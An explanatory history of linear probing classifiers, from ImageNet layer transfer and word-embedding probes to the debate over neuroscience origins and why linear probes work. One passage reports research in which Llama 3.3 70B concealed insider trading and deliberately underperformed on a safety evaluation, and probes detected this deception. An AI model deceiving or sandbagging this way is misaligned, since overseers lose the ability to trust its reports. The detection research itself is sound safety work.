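Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained an eight-layer relative of AlexNet on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The paper mainly presents a way to display the patterns that activate a network's units. But Zeiler and Fergus also wanted to know whether the layers would be useful for other sets of pictures. They kept the lower layers with their weights fixed, discarded the rest, and trained a linear support vector machine on the output. They did this for two smaller collections, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256, with 30 and 60 training images per class:

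| Highest layer kept | Caltech-101 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 24.6% |
| 2 | 66.2% | 39.6% |
| 3 | 72.3% | 46.0% |
| 4 | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 86.2% | 65.6% |
| 7 | 85.5% | 71.7% |

Zeiler and Fergus write that accuracy rose steadily as they kept more layers and was highest when they kept them all. This description fits their Caltech-256 results. On Caltech-101, accuracy stopped rising after layer 5, since the change from 86.2% to 85.5% is within the margin of error.

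Zeiler and Fergus found 44 Caltech-101 images and 243 Caltech-256 images that were also in ImageNet. They removed these from the ImageNet training set and retrained the network, so it had not seen the test pictures. They also trained the same architecture from scratch on Caltech-101 alone. This network reached only 46.5% accuracy, about as good as a linear classifier on the first layer of the ImageNet network. The high accuracy of the upper layers therefore depends on what the network learned from ImageNet.

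The layers also differ in size, which complicates the comparison. For each image, the first layer produces 290,400 values (96 maps of 55 by 55), and the fifth produces 9,216. A classifier that uses the whole first layer has far more weights to fit with the about 3,000 training images from Caltech-101, so some of its disadvantage may come from overfitting.

### Probes that leave the network alone

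In a paper on this kind of measurement, Alain and Bengio named it a "probe". They started from the data processing inequality, which means that later layers can't add information about the picture. Layers can, however, make the information easier to use. To illustrate the difference, Alain and Bengio printed a picture of a lion next to its computer file written in hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information as the picture, but nobody could quickly recognize the lion from them.

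The last layer of an image classifier is itself a linear classifier, so the earlier layers have to deliver the information in a form it can use. Alain and Bengio wanted to see how far each layer had got. For layer k, with activations h_k, they trained

f_k(h_k) = softmax(W·h_k + b)

with separate weights W and b for every layer. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which for one picture is −ln p, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct class. A probe that gives the right class a probability of 0.8 incurs a loss of 0.22, and one that gives it 0.1 incurs a loss of 2.30. For a linear probe this loss is convex, meaning that training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. Differences between layers therefore shouldn't come from luck in training the probes.

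Alain and Bengio could attach probes while the network was still learning. A network learns by working backwards from the error at its output, calculating how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and adjusting the weights to reduce it. These calculated effects are called gradients. If a probe's gradients reached the layer it was attached to, that layer would learn to reduce the probe's error, and the probe would change what it was supposed to measure. So Alain and Bengio blocked the gradients between each probe and its layer. They compared their probes to thermometers that take the temperature in many places at once.

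Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, has an extra classifier that branches off partway through the network. Unlike a probe's gradients, this branch's gradients flow back into the network, because the branch is meant to help with training. Probes showed that it was slightly ahead of the main output early in training.

Some early layers of Inception v3 have a few million activations, so a probe for 1,000 classes would need billions of weights and take up more storage than the whole network. Alain and Bengio therefore kept only 1,000 randomly chosen activations at each location in the network. This favoured smaller layers, since 1,000 activations might be a quarter of one layer but less than a four-hundredth of another, and they admit they found no fair solution. For ResNet-50, they instead averaged each feature map over all positions. Both methods also make a probe less likely to memorise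 its training examples.

### ResNet-50

ResNet-50 is built mainly from 16 blocks. Each block takes its input x and adds a correction r(x) to it, so the output is x + r(x). Alain and Bengio used a network that had already learned the 1,000 ImageNet categories, trained a probe after each block, and measured its error on held-out pictures:

| Location | Numbers per picture after averaging | Probe error |
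|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.99 |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57, 0.51 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.31 |

Guessing would give an error of 0.999. The error falls at every step except from block 7 to block 8, where it rises by 0.01.

We can learn little about the pixels from the 0.99 at the input, because averaging over positions reduces a colour photograph to its mean red, green and blue values, which are not enough to recognise a thousand kinds of object.

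The number of inputs to the probe also grows with depth, and a probe with more inputs can do better for that reason alone. But the number of inputs is constant within each row of the table, and 0.53 of the 0.63 drop in error from block 1 to block 16 occurs between blocks in the same row. Most of the improvement must therefore have another cause.

Alain and Bengio found the regularity surprising. Training penalises errors only at the final output, so it doesn't require block 5 to be more useful to a linear classifier than block 4. They had wondered whether the blocks of a ResNet refine one representation little by little or transform it more fundamentally at certain points. The gradual decline fits refinement better. But a probe for ImageNet categories would not detect a reorganisation that left the categories equally easy to separate.

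### What a network can do before it learns anything

Another of Alain and Bengio's experiments makes all these numbers harder to interpret. They placed probes before and after each operation of a small network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Before the network had learned anything, when all its weights were still random, a probe on the pixels had an error of 8%, and probes on the layers above brought it down to 2%.

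The largest improvement came from the first step that replaces negative sums with zero. The two light sensors from an earlier section show why such a step can help even with random weights. There, a linear classifier could tell edges from uniform patches only with the help of a third unit, which multiplied the two sensors. Suppose instead that we draw the third unit's weights blindly and get

h = max(0, 0.7x₁ − 0.4x₂ − 0.1)

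| Pattern | x₁ | x₂ | h | −2x₁ + x₂ + 5h − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, both dark | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Uniform, both lit | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Edge, right side lit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Edge, left side lit | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The last column separates the classes perfectly. Any unit of this kind works if both of its weights are nonzero and its sum is positive for some of the four patterns and negative for others. Only the probe needs training. A layer with many random units supplies many such features, and the probe picks out the useful ones.

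So a high probe accuracy doesn't show that training taught the network the property. The accuracy might come from the pixels, the architecture, or a random nonlinear expansion of the input. A better measure is the improvement in accuracy over the same network with random weights. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's review of the method, describes several later studies of language models that used this baseline and found that a classifier can extract a good deal even from random features. The probes in the MNIST network improved at almost every layer after training, but a drop in error from 8% to 2% would not have been evidence of learning.

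### Finding an unused half

Alain and Bengio also used probes to diagnose a network they had designed to fail. It had 128 layers of 128 units each, far too many layers for MNIST, and would not normally train. They then added a connection that carried the input past the first half of the layers directly into the second half. With this shortcut the network trained, and anyone who watched only its output error would have thought the problem was solved.

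The probes showed that the first half was still unused. Its weights weren't zero, but no useful signal passed through it, and the network had learned to classify digits with the second half alone. A linear probe can miss information, but the conclusion is plausible here because the second half received the input directly and didn't need the first half.

All of these probes predicted the categories the network had learned to predict, or similar ones. Alain and Bengio noted that the same method could test whether any part of a network has information about any other factor a researcher can label. Language researchers had already begun to run such tests.

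### Grammar in word vectors

Programs that process language usually represent each word as a vector of a few hundred numbers, called an embedding. They learn these vectors from large amounts of text, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. By 2015 there were many ways to compute embeddings. Researchers mostly judged embeddings by whether similar words had similar vectors, or by whether using the embeddings improved a larger system, such as a sentence parser. They could learn little from either test about what information the vectors contained.

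Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers to predict grammatical properties of a word from its vector alone. He used six kinds of embedding and seven languages, including Basque, Hungarian and Polish. The properties were the word's part of speech, gender, case, number and tense, the part of speech of the word it depends on, and its grammatical relation to that word.

Köhn compared each classifier's accuracy with a baseline and an upper bound. The baseline was the accuracy from always choosing the most common class. The upper bound was below 100% because each word has only one vector. The English word "put" can be present or past tense, but its vector is the same, so any classifier will be wrong about some of its uses. Köhn estimated the upper bound by giving each word the class that word had most often. The better embeddings came close to this bound on all the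 tasks.

Köhn's classifier scored 94.4% at predicting part of speech from a widely used embedding called skip-gram. Earlier researchers had sorted similar vectors into 1,000 clusters without using labels and then assigned a part of speech to each cluster. They scored 81.1% or 85.8%, depending on how many neighbouring words the embedding took into account, whereas Köhn's score was the same with both settings. He suggested that the clustering had discarded information.

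He chose a linear classifier partly for what success would show about the arrangement of the vectors. Like the one in the 2005 IT experiment, it picks the class c with the largest weighted sum f_c. Suppose it assigns the vectors x and y to class c. Any point on the line between them has the form z = (1 − λ)x + λy, with λ between 0 and 1, and for every class

f(z) = (1 − λ)f(x) + λf(y)

Since f_c is larger than every other sum at both x and y, it is also larger at z. So each class occupies a single convex region, with no holes or detached pieces. High accuracy means that most nouns, for example, lie in one such region.

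Scores also differed between kinds of embedding. With 200 numbers per word, most kinds averaged between 80% and 82% across the tasks, while GloVe, another popular embedding, averaged about 70%. With only ten numbers per word, the embedding trained on grammatically related words scored 8 points lower than it had with 200, and the other kinds that Köhn compared at both sizes scored between 16 and 23 points lower.

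Belinkov names Köhn's study and another from 2015, by Gupta and colleagues, as perhaps the first probing studies. Gupta and colleagues trained a logistic regression to recover facts about named things, such as a country's area or economic output, from the word vectors for their names. The next year, Shi, Padhi and Knight trained classifiers on the hidden activations of a neural translation system instead of on word vectors. Unlike older translation systems, this one had no explicit components for grammar, so they wanted to know what grammar it had learned, and how much.

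### Who did what to whom

In "the school hired the professor", the school is the agent, the one that acts, and the professor is the patient, the one acted upon. Swapping the two nouns reverses these roles without changing which words the sentence contains. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016) used sentences of this kind in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks* to test whether a vector for a whole sentence records who did what.

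They compared three ways to produce a sentence vector. Two simply average the vectors of the words, using GloVe in one case and an embedding called Paragram in the other. The third, Skip-Thought, comes from a network that processes the words in order and learns by predicting the neighbouring sentences. For each task, Ettinger and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, on 1,000 sentences and tested it on 500 others:

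| Task | GloVe average | Paragram average | Skip-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain "school"? | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Does it mention a human? | 99.9% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| Is "school" the agent? | 48.0% | 48.6% | 91.2% |

For the second task, none of the human nouns in the test sentences had appeared in training, so the classifier had to generalise to new words. For the third, every sentence contained "school", so the classifier could not rely on the word's presence.

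The averages had to fail at the third task. Suppose the vector for "school" is (4, 1), for "hired" (0, 2) and for "professor" (2, 3). Leaving out "the", both "the school hired the professor" and "the professor hired the school" average to (2, 2), and no classifier can distinguish two identical vectors. With 500 test sentences, guessing would typically give an accuracy within about two percentage points of 50%, so we should expect results like 48% and 49%. This result is useful because it shows the test coming out negative when it should.

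Is the 91% evidence that Skip-Thought vectors represent agents? Ettinger and colleagues were cautious, because their sentences varied only between active and passive, and a few simple rules about word order would be enough to solve the task:

| Sentence | "School" first? | Passive? | "School" is the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The school hired the professor | yes | no | yes |
| The professor hired the school | no | no | no |
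| The professor was hired by the school | no | yes | yes |
| The school was hired by the professor | yes | yes | no |

The school is the agent when exactly one of the two middle columns contains a yes. This is the same problem as with the two light sensors. If a vector had one number for word position, another for the passive, and nothing else useful, a linear classifier could get at most 75% right when the four sentence types are equally common. Skip-Thought's 91% therefore suggests that its vectors make some combination of the two explicit, but that combination could be as shallow as a feature for the phrase "by the school".

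To rule out such cues, Ettinger and colleagues proposed harder sentences, such as "the professor that liked the school recommended the researcher", where "school" comes right before "recommended" although the professor did the recommending. They planned to use these sentences in a larger data set and did not test them in this experiment.

### Word order where there is none

In the same month, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested averaged word vectors on another question about order. Their classifier received a sentence vector and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and had to decide which word came first. Its accuracy was 70%, where chance was 50%.

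An average contains no information about order, so the 70% must have another source. Adi and colleagues repeated the test with only the two words, and accuracy dropped by only about 3 points. Some words tend to come before others in English, and the classifier had learned these tendencies in training. When the team shuffled the words of every sentence, accuracy fell to 50%. A researcher who compared the 70% only with chance might have concluded that averaged vectors encode word order. Ettinger's group avoided this mistake by using the same words in both roles.

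Adi and colleagues used 200,000 sentences from Wikipedia and compared the averages with the vectors of a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word, updating a single vector. They had trained it so that a second network could reconstruct the sentence from that vector. Its best version scored 91% on word order. It did almost as well on shuffled sentences, but the reconstruction became much worse, which suggests that most of the knowledge of English was in the second network. Researchers usually discard the second network and keep the sentence vectors.

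They also tested whether a classifier could tell which of eight length ranges a sentence fell into. Always picking the most common range would be right 20% of the time. The classifier was right 82% to 87% of the time with the recurrent network's vectors, given enough dimensions, and 45% to 65% of the time with the averages. The result for the averages surprised the researchers, because dividing by the number of words should remove information about length. Replacing every word with a random one barely lowered the averages' score, so the choice of words was not the main cause.

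The explanation is statistical. Treat the word vectors v₁ to vₙ as independent draws that average out to zero, each with a mean squared length of s². In the squared length of their average, the products of different words cancel on average, which leaves

E‖(v₁ + … + vₙ)/n‖² = s²/n

The averaged vector therefore typically has a length of about s/√n, so the vector for a 36-word sentence is about half as long as the vector for a nine-word sentence.

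A linear classifier might not have found this. If the averages point in all directions, those of short sentences form a shell around those of long ones, and no flat boundary can separate the two. Adi and colleagues used a small neural network with one hidden layer, which can learn a closed boundary. Their length result may therefore depend on the power of the probe as well as on the content of the vectors.

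### Probes on large language models

The language models of 2025 and 2026 are far larger, but the method has hardly changed. A model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a vector for every token. Researchers still train linear classifiers on these vectors. Many are now less interested in grammar than in whether a model is lying or helping someone do harm, and they want to use probes to monitor models as they run. A linear probe adds little computation because the model already computes the vectors.

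Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tested this on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They trained probes on simple material, such as responses the model gave when instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes in more realistic settings, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one was between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the test. Newsome, Britten and colleagues applied the same measure to the spike counts of single neurons.

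At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe flagged 95% to 99% of deceptive ones, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged this insufficient for a robust defence. If only one response in a thousand were deceptive, more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Among 100,000 responses, the probe would flag at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 1,000 honest ones.

Probes have since moved from experiments into products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect misuse of Google's models, and reports that existing designs had trouble when inputs changed from short to very long.

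## Did visual-cortex studies inspire probing?

Several authors have concluded that neuroscience inspired probing, because decoding came first and the two methods use nearly the same arithmetic. "Inspired" can mean four different things here: that neuroscientists did this first, that the two methods are the same, that machine-learning researchers credited neuroscience, or that the idea passed from one field to the other through a paper somebody read or a person who worked in both.

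Most people who say that visual-cortex studies inspired probing probably mean that the idea passed from one field to the other, which is also the hardest claim to prove. Two fields can use the same method decades apart without any contact. Researchers can also acknowledge a similar method that they learned about only after designing their own.

### Neuroscientists were first

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky write in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) that training a model to probe a system's internal representations "originated in neuroscience", and that several groups later introduced the idea to the study of artificial networks. They cite Cox and Savoy (2003) on object categories, Kamitani and Tong (2005) on edge orientation, and Mitchell and colleagues (2008) on the meanings of nouns as early examples from neuroscience. For artificial networks, they cite four papers from 2016, including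 those by Ettinger and colleagues and by Alain and Bengio.

Both dates could be earlier, but neuroscience would still come first. Eskandar and colleagues had trained decoders on recordings from inferior temporal (IT) cortex by 1991. In machine learning, Montavon and colleagues fitted simple models to a network's layers in 2011, Zeiler and Fergus trained classifiers on layers in 2013, and Köhn trained them on word vectors in 2015. Vision researchers were also earlier to study artificial units this way, as Serre and colleagues trained classifiers on the units of a computer model in 2005. This order could be wrong only if all these researchers missed an older machine-learning study.

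The study by Mitchell and colleagues is a looser precedent than the other two. Its title describes predicting brain activity from the meanings of nouns, so its model is an encoder. Ivanova and colleagues define probes broadly enough to include encoders, but they note that the vast majority of probes for artificial networks had been decoders.

Being first is weak evidence of influence. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", which machine-learning researchers now use for the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of activations. The phrase appeared in a 1976 cognitive-science paper, where it meant that people encode numbers along an imaginary line, and in a 2001 paper on how animals order stimuli. The current meaning became popular in 2022, and 447 new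 papers used the phrase in 2025. Someone who knew only the dates might credit psychologists with an idea they never proposed. The parallel with probing is imperfect, because decoding and probing are the same idea under different names, while here the same phrase was used for different ideas.

### The shared part is the classifier

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, call linear probing "essentially equivalent" to multi-voxel pattern analysis, the fMRI method that Norman and colleagues described in 2006. They point out that a voxel averages over many neurons, while researchers can read every unit of a language model exactly, but the steps of the analysis are the same.

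This similarity is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because both fields used general-purpose classifiers that neither had invented for this task. Gochin and colleagues took linear discriminant analysis from statistics, and Hung and colleagues took the support vector machine from machine learning. Ettinger and colleagues used logistic regression, which is also standard in medicine and economics. Anyone who has lists of numbers with labels, and wants to know whether the numbers predict the labels, is likely to try one of these methods, so the two fields could easily have arrived at the same procedure independently.

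Better evidence of contact between the fields would be a shared practice that researchers couldn't have learned from a statistics textbook. Neuroscientists had several by 2016, but machine-learning researchers seem to have adopted few of them. Neuroscientists often treat encoders and decoders as a pair, while probing researchers built almost nothing but decoders. Hung and colleagues used randomly assigned groups of pictures as a control in 2005, but John Hewitt and Percy Liang didn't propose a similar check for probes until 2019.

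Hewitt also co-wrote the 2021 paper to bring insights from neuroscience to people who design probes. There would have been little need for it if researchers had learned those insights along with the method. So the first probing researchers probably didn't learn the technique by studying the decoding literature closely. They could still have picked up the basic idea from a talk or a conversation, without hearing about the precautions.

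### What the researchers of 2016 wrote

After explaining the reasoning behind their method, Ettinger and colleagues wrote that it "resembles" the decoding of human brain activation in studies of language understanding, and cited a 2015 paper by Frankland and Greene. In the same sentence they cited earlier work by Gupta and colleagues on word vectors.

So they knew about brain decoding by the time they wrote the paper. But "resembles" only describes a similarity, not where they got the idea. If we read it as acknowledging a debt to Frankland and Greene, we should read it as acknowledging an equal debt to Gupta and colleagues.

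They also named a forerunner, TSNLP, and considered the reasoning behind it similar to their own. TSNLP was a 1994 collection of test sentences for parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Its designers tested one grammatical phenomenon at a time to pinpoint what a parser got wrong.

The problem Ettinger and colleagues wanted to solve also came from language technology. In one popular benchmark, the task was to judge whether two sentences contradict each other, and a program could find 86.4% of the contradictions just by checking for a negation such as "not". A high score therefore didn't show that a sentence vector captured the meaning of the sentence. The researchers wanted tests without such shortcuts, and that aim didn't require knowledge of brain research.

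The neuroscience reference that Ettinger's group cites is also about language, not vision. Researchers who decode language from brain scans may well have learned the technique from earlier work on visual cortex. Visual decoding would then have influenced this probe indirectly, but Ettinger's group didn't trace the history that far.

Alain and Bengio cited no neuroscience, either among the 11 references in the first version of their paper, from October 2016, or among the 28 in a later version. They justified their method with information theory. Later layers can't add information about the picture, so Alain and Bengio measured how well a linear classifier could use what each layer contains.

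DiCarlo and Cox had made nearly the same argument about the retina and IT in 2007. Independent reasoning is a simpler explanation for the close resemblance than borrowing. Anyone who applies information theory to a series of processing stages finds that later stages can't add information about the input (the data processing inequality), and so needs another way to describe what those stages achieve. A linear classifier was an obvious choice, because image-recognition networks already end in one.

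A missing citation doesn't prove there was no influence. For example, Bengio certainly knew the 2011 paper by Montavon and colleagues, which he had edited, but it is missing from the 2016 reference list and appears only in the later one.

Some rough numbers show how much weight a missing citation deserves. Suppose we begin by thinking it equally likely that neuroscience did or didn't influence Alain and Bengio. Suppose also that authors who owed something to neuroscience would leave it out of a short reference list 70% of the time. Authors who owed it nothing would leave it out 95% of the time, and otherwise mention it as a parallel. The missing citation then lowers the probability of influence from 50% to

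0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95) = 42%

With a longer list, authors who had borrowed the idea might omit the source only 40% of the time, and the probability would fall to 30%. These inputs are invented, but the result is typical. A missing citation should make us only somewhat more doubtful, unless authors almost always cite what influenced them.

### Sources within machine learning

Machine-learning researchers could also have arrived at probes without neuroscience. In the first version of their paper, Alain and Bengio cited two works that together supplied most of what they needed. Yosinski and colleagues (2014) had tried to find where in a network features stop being useful for pictures in general and become specific to one data set, so researchers were already asking what each layer contributes.

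The other work was the paper describing Inception. Blocking the gradients from Inception's extra classifier would turn it into a probe, a comparison Alain and Bengio made themselves. Their 128-layer network wouldn't train by itself, so they attached a linear classifier after every 16 layers and let these classifiers affect the training, which then succeeded. They said that these classifiers were not probes, and put separate probes on every layer to observe the training.

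They introduced the method by asking what adding more layers does, where information flows in a network with several branches, and whether extra classifiers help. These are practical questions about building networks. Neuroscientists have little reason to ask any of them, because they can't add layers to a monkey's cortex.

In language research, probing grew out of attempts to evaluate word vectors. In his short history of probing, Belinkov covers these studies, then work on sentence vectors and recurrent networks. He doesn't mention neuroscience there, and says a main motive was that the representations were opaque. He quotes Adi and colleagues, who wrote that "little is known" about the information in different sentence vectors, and Conneau and colleagues, who made a similar complaint in 2018.

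Belinkov is a useful source because he took part in these events and co-wrote the paper by Adi and colleagues. He also knew some neuroscience, since elsewhere in the review he cites a method that neuroscientists developed. But he wrote only a few paragraphs of history, and he may not have known what gave other groups the idea.

Ivanova and colleagues wrote their very different history in the same year. They cite Belinkov's review but not the papers by Köhn or by Gupta and colleagues. Without those two papers, the step from brain imaging to the probes of 2016 looks more direct than it was.

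Several groups published similar methods within months of each other in 2016, under different names. Ettinger and colleagues called theirs "probing", Adi and colleagues "auxiliary prediction tasks", and Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema "diagnostic classifiers". If they had all taken the method from neuroscience, we might expect them to have kept a term from that field, such as "decoder" or "readout".

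A more likely common cause is that neural networks had recently become very good at tasks such as image recognition and translation, and researchers didn't understand how they worked. This would explain why so many groups began probing at about the same time. Decoding from fMRI was more than a decade old by then, so it can't explain the timing, but it could have helped some of these researchers decide what to try.

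### Looking for a route

Another method, representational similarity analysis, did move from neuroscience to machine learning. Kriegeskorte and colleagues published it in 2008. It compares two systems by checking whether they treat the same stimuli as similar. Keller and Eisenmann describe how researchers developed it for brain measurements and later applied it to artificial networks. Lepori and McCoy's 2020 paper on BERT, an early language model, still uses the method's full name in its title, which begins "Picking BERT's Brain".

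The evidence that visual-cortex studies inspired probing is much weaker. Kernel analysis is the best-documented link between the two fields, but it moved from machine learning to neuroscience, when Cadieu and colleagues in DiCarlo's laboratory adopted it. Alain and Bengio later cited the 2011 paper that introduced the method, so both groups knew that paper. This doesn't mean that Alain and Bengio took anything from DiCarlo's laboratory, and even their longer reference list includes nothing by Cadieu, Hung or DiCarlo.

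There were other opportunities for contact, such as the machine-learning conference where Eskandar and colleagues presented their work on IT. In 2018, Belinkov completed his doctoral thesis on the internal representations of language and speech systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Hung and colleagues had run the 2005 experiment. But it is a large university, and the experiment and the thesis are 13 years apart. An interview or letter in which an early probing researcher recalled where the idea came from would be far better evidence than a shared university.

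### How later authors tell the story

Keller and Eisenmann wrote in July 2026 that the linear-probe approach is "heavily inspired" by neuroscientific methods. They support this by describing how multi-voxel pattern analysis works, which shows that the two methods are similar but not that one led to the other. They cite Alain and Bengio's paper for probes, which cites no neuroscience.

Later in the same chapter, they write that the similarity hints at a possible convergence of the two disciplines. That differs from saying one inspired the other, because fields that converge start out separate. The chapter is an introduction to language models and wasn't meant to settle a historical question, so "inspired" may just be a loose way to say "similar".

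*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) looks for parallels between research on artificial networks and the study of the mind. It compares the search for meaningful single units in a network to neuroscientists' idea of a "gnostic cell", also called a grandmother cell. It also compares the growing interest in what happens inside networks to psychology's shift in the 1960s from studying behaviour to studying mental representations. Yet when it introduces probing, it doesn't trace the method to neuroscience. It justifies linear probes with reasons from machine learning, such as the need for a network's last layer to make classes linearly separable.

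The authors who make the strongest claims about origins were not among those who introduced probing in 2016. They may be right anyway, but they offer no evidence beyond the dates and the resemblance. The neuroscience they cite also has little to do with recordings from neurons:

| Who draws the connection | Neuroscience cited | Subject | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettinger and colleagues | Frankland and Greene (2015) | Language understanding | Human brain activation |
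| Ivanova and colleagues | Cox and Savoy (2003) | Object categories | fMRI |
| Ivanova and colleagues | Kamitani and Tong (2005) | Edge orientation | fMRI |
| Ivanova and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues (2008) | Meanings of nouns | fMRI |
| Keller and Eisenmann | Norman and colleagues (2006) | Pattern analysis in general | fMRI |

Two of the five works are experiments on visual cortex, and both measured blood flow in people. None of these authors cites the 2005 experiment on IT as a source of probing, although its design is closer to a probe than that of most fMRI studies: it measured each recording site separately and included a test on changed images. If neuroscience inspired probes, these citations make human brain imaging a more likely source than electrode recordings in monkeys.

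A route from neuroscience to probing is much easier to document for work after 2021. Ivanova and colleagues say their paper came out of a collaboration organised through a conference on computational cognitive science, where a group had been debating linear models of brain data. Hewitt, one of the co-authors, already worked on probes, so this debate reached at least one probing researcher directly. He and his co-authors then advised others in the field on when to use an encoder instead of a decoder, and how complicated a mapping a probe should be able to learn.

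## Why the classifier is kept linear

A decoder's expressivity is the range of mappings it can learn. A linear classifier can only place a flat boundary, so it is much less expressive than a neural network with a large hidden layer. Researchers chose to make most of the decoders and many of the probes described so far linear, usually because a linear classifier resembles whatever receives the activity next.

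### What the next stage could compute

A neuron roughly compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, as a linear classifier does. Hung and colleagues compared several classifiers on their IT recordings and chose the linear support vector machine for the main analysis because cortex could easily implement it. If a more expressive decoder succeeded, that wouldn't show that one neuron could read out the category in a single step, because the decoder might do work that takes the brain several more stages.

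Kriegeskorte and Douglas also prefer decoders that a single neuron could implement, but they include some simple nonlinear ones. An example is a unit that responds most strongly to one stored pattern and less to patterns farther from it, like the S units in the model by Serre and colleagues.

In an artificial network, we know exactly what the next stage computes. A unit in the next layer returns

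g(w·h + b)

where h is the current layer's response vector and g is the nonlinear function. If g replaces negative sums with zero, the unit is active on one side of the boundary w·h + b = 0 and silent on the other. A linear probe that separates two classes has therefore found weights that a unit in the next layer could use to separate them. This assumes that the unit receives input from the whole layer, which isn't true in a convolutional network, where each unit sees only a small patch. The argument is strongest for the last layer of a classifier, because the network's own output is a linear classifier of that layer.

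### Objections to the linear limit

A neuron receives most of its inputs on branches called dendrites. Ivanova and colleagues point out that many computations in dendrites are nonlinear, so a neuron may be able to use information that a linear classifier misses. Take the two light sensors again, where no linear classifier can separate edges (one sensor lit) from uniform patches. Suppose a neuron has two branches, each of which passes on its weighted sum only if the sum is positive:

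f = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The result is 1 for both edges and 0 for both uniform patches, so a single neuron of this kind can detect edges.

The same formula describes two units in an artificial layer and a third unit that adds their outputs. Ivanova and colleagues raise the corresponding objection for language models, where most transformations between layers are nonlinear. They consider a linear decoder a reasonable stand-in for the next stage in many studies, but want researchers to explain the choice.

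Networks also store some properties in nonlinear arrangements. The survey by Lee and colleagues includes a recurrent network that represents a word's position in concentric shells, and a flat boundary can't separate an inner shell from the one around it. The survey also includes transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The circle is less of a problem for a linear classifier, because a straight line can separate any day from the other six. A linear probe could therefore identify the day perfectly, but its accuracy wouldn't reveal that Sunday lies next to Monday.

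Sometimes a linear probe fails because the researcher chose the wrong property. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Nanda and colleagues probed a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes were only 62% to 75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones. Probes that instead distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99% accuracy in the fourth layer.

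For example, let m be +1 for a piece that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's piece. Let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour of the piece is the product m·t, with +1 for black. No weighted sum of m and t gives this product, just as no weighted sum of the two light sensors detects edges. A nonlinear probe could multiply m by t and report the colour accurately. A researcher might then conclude that the network represents colour, when it represents only whose piece it is and whose turn it is.

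### Why linear probes work in language models

Linear probes often work in language models despite all these nonlinear steps. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the architecture requires this. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, and every layer adds its output to that vector. The last step multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a score for each possible next token. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, also apply a matrix to the vectors they carry. Saurez and colleagues call these steps linear interfaces, and argue that any property read through one must lie in the same directions in every context.

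Their proof assumes that an interface reads a property from the vector h through a fixed weighted sum w·h, and that the result depends only on the property. If the property has the same value in two contexts, the sum is also the same, so the two vectors can differ only in directions at right angles to w. Everything the interface reads about the property therefore lies along w, which is the same in every context.

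The proof is valid but explains less than the title suggests, because the definition of a property already requires it to be linearly decodable. The proof doesn't show which properties a network will make linearly decodable, or what happens to those the network uses only through nonlinear steps.

Saurez and colleagues also trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic with 97 numbers, and replaced its linear output step with a small nonlinear network. This output network was about 95% accurate on validation data, but a linear probe on the same input vectors was about 20% accurate, compared with 1% for guessing. In some runs, the transformer arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. So when the output step is nonlinear, training doesn't always produce a solution that a linear probe can read.

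If an accurate model has the usual linear output step, some linear probe will succeed on its last layer, because the output step is itself a linear probe. The success of linear probes on intermediate layers is harder to explain. Lee and colleagues note that two earlier theoretical accounts apply only to the last layer, and warn against using them to justify claims about the others. Saurez and colleagues' argument also applies to intermediate layers, because there are attention heads throughout the network, but it covers only what those heads read linearly.

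Some more direct evidence comes from Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. If a property has the same direction in every context, the vector for the word "France" should resemble the vectors for phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In four sets of categories, including countries and emotions, a category's name matched its own phrases more closely than other categories' phrases in between 86% and 98% of attention heads.

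### Choosing expressivity by research goal

Ivanova and colleagues don't recommend one level of expressivity for every study. They advise researchers to decide what they want to find out, and then choose the model's direction and expressivity accordingly:

| Research goal | Model | Expressivity |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether activity predicts a property at all | Decoder | Unlimited |
| Compare how well different sets of properties explain the activity | Encoder | Unlimited, unless a theory requires a limit |
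| Find activity to alter in a causal experiment | Either | Unlimited |
| Test whether a later stage could easily use a property | Decoder | Matched to what that stage can compute |
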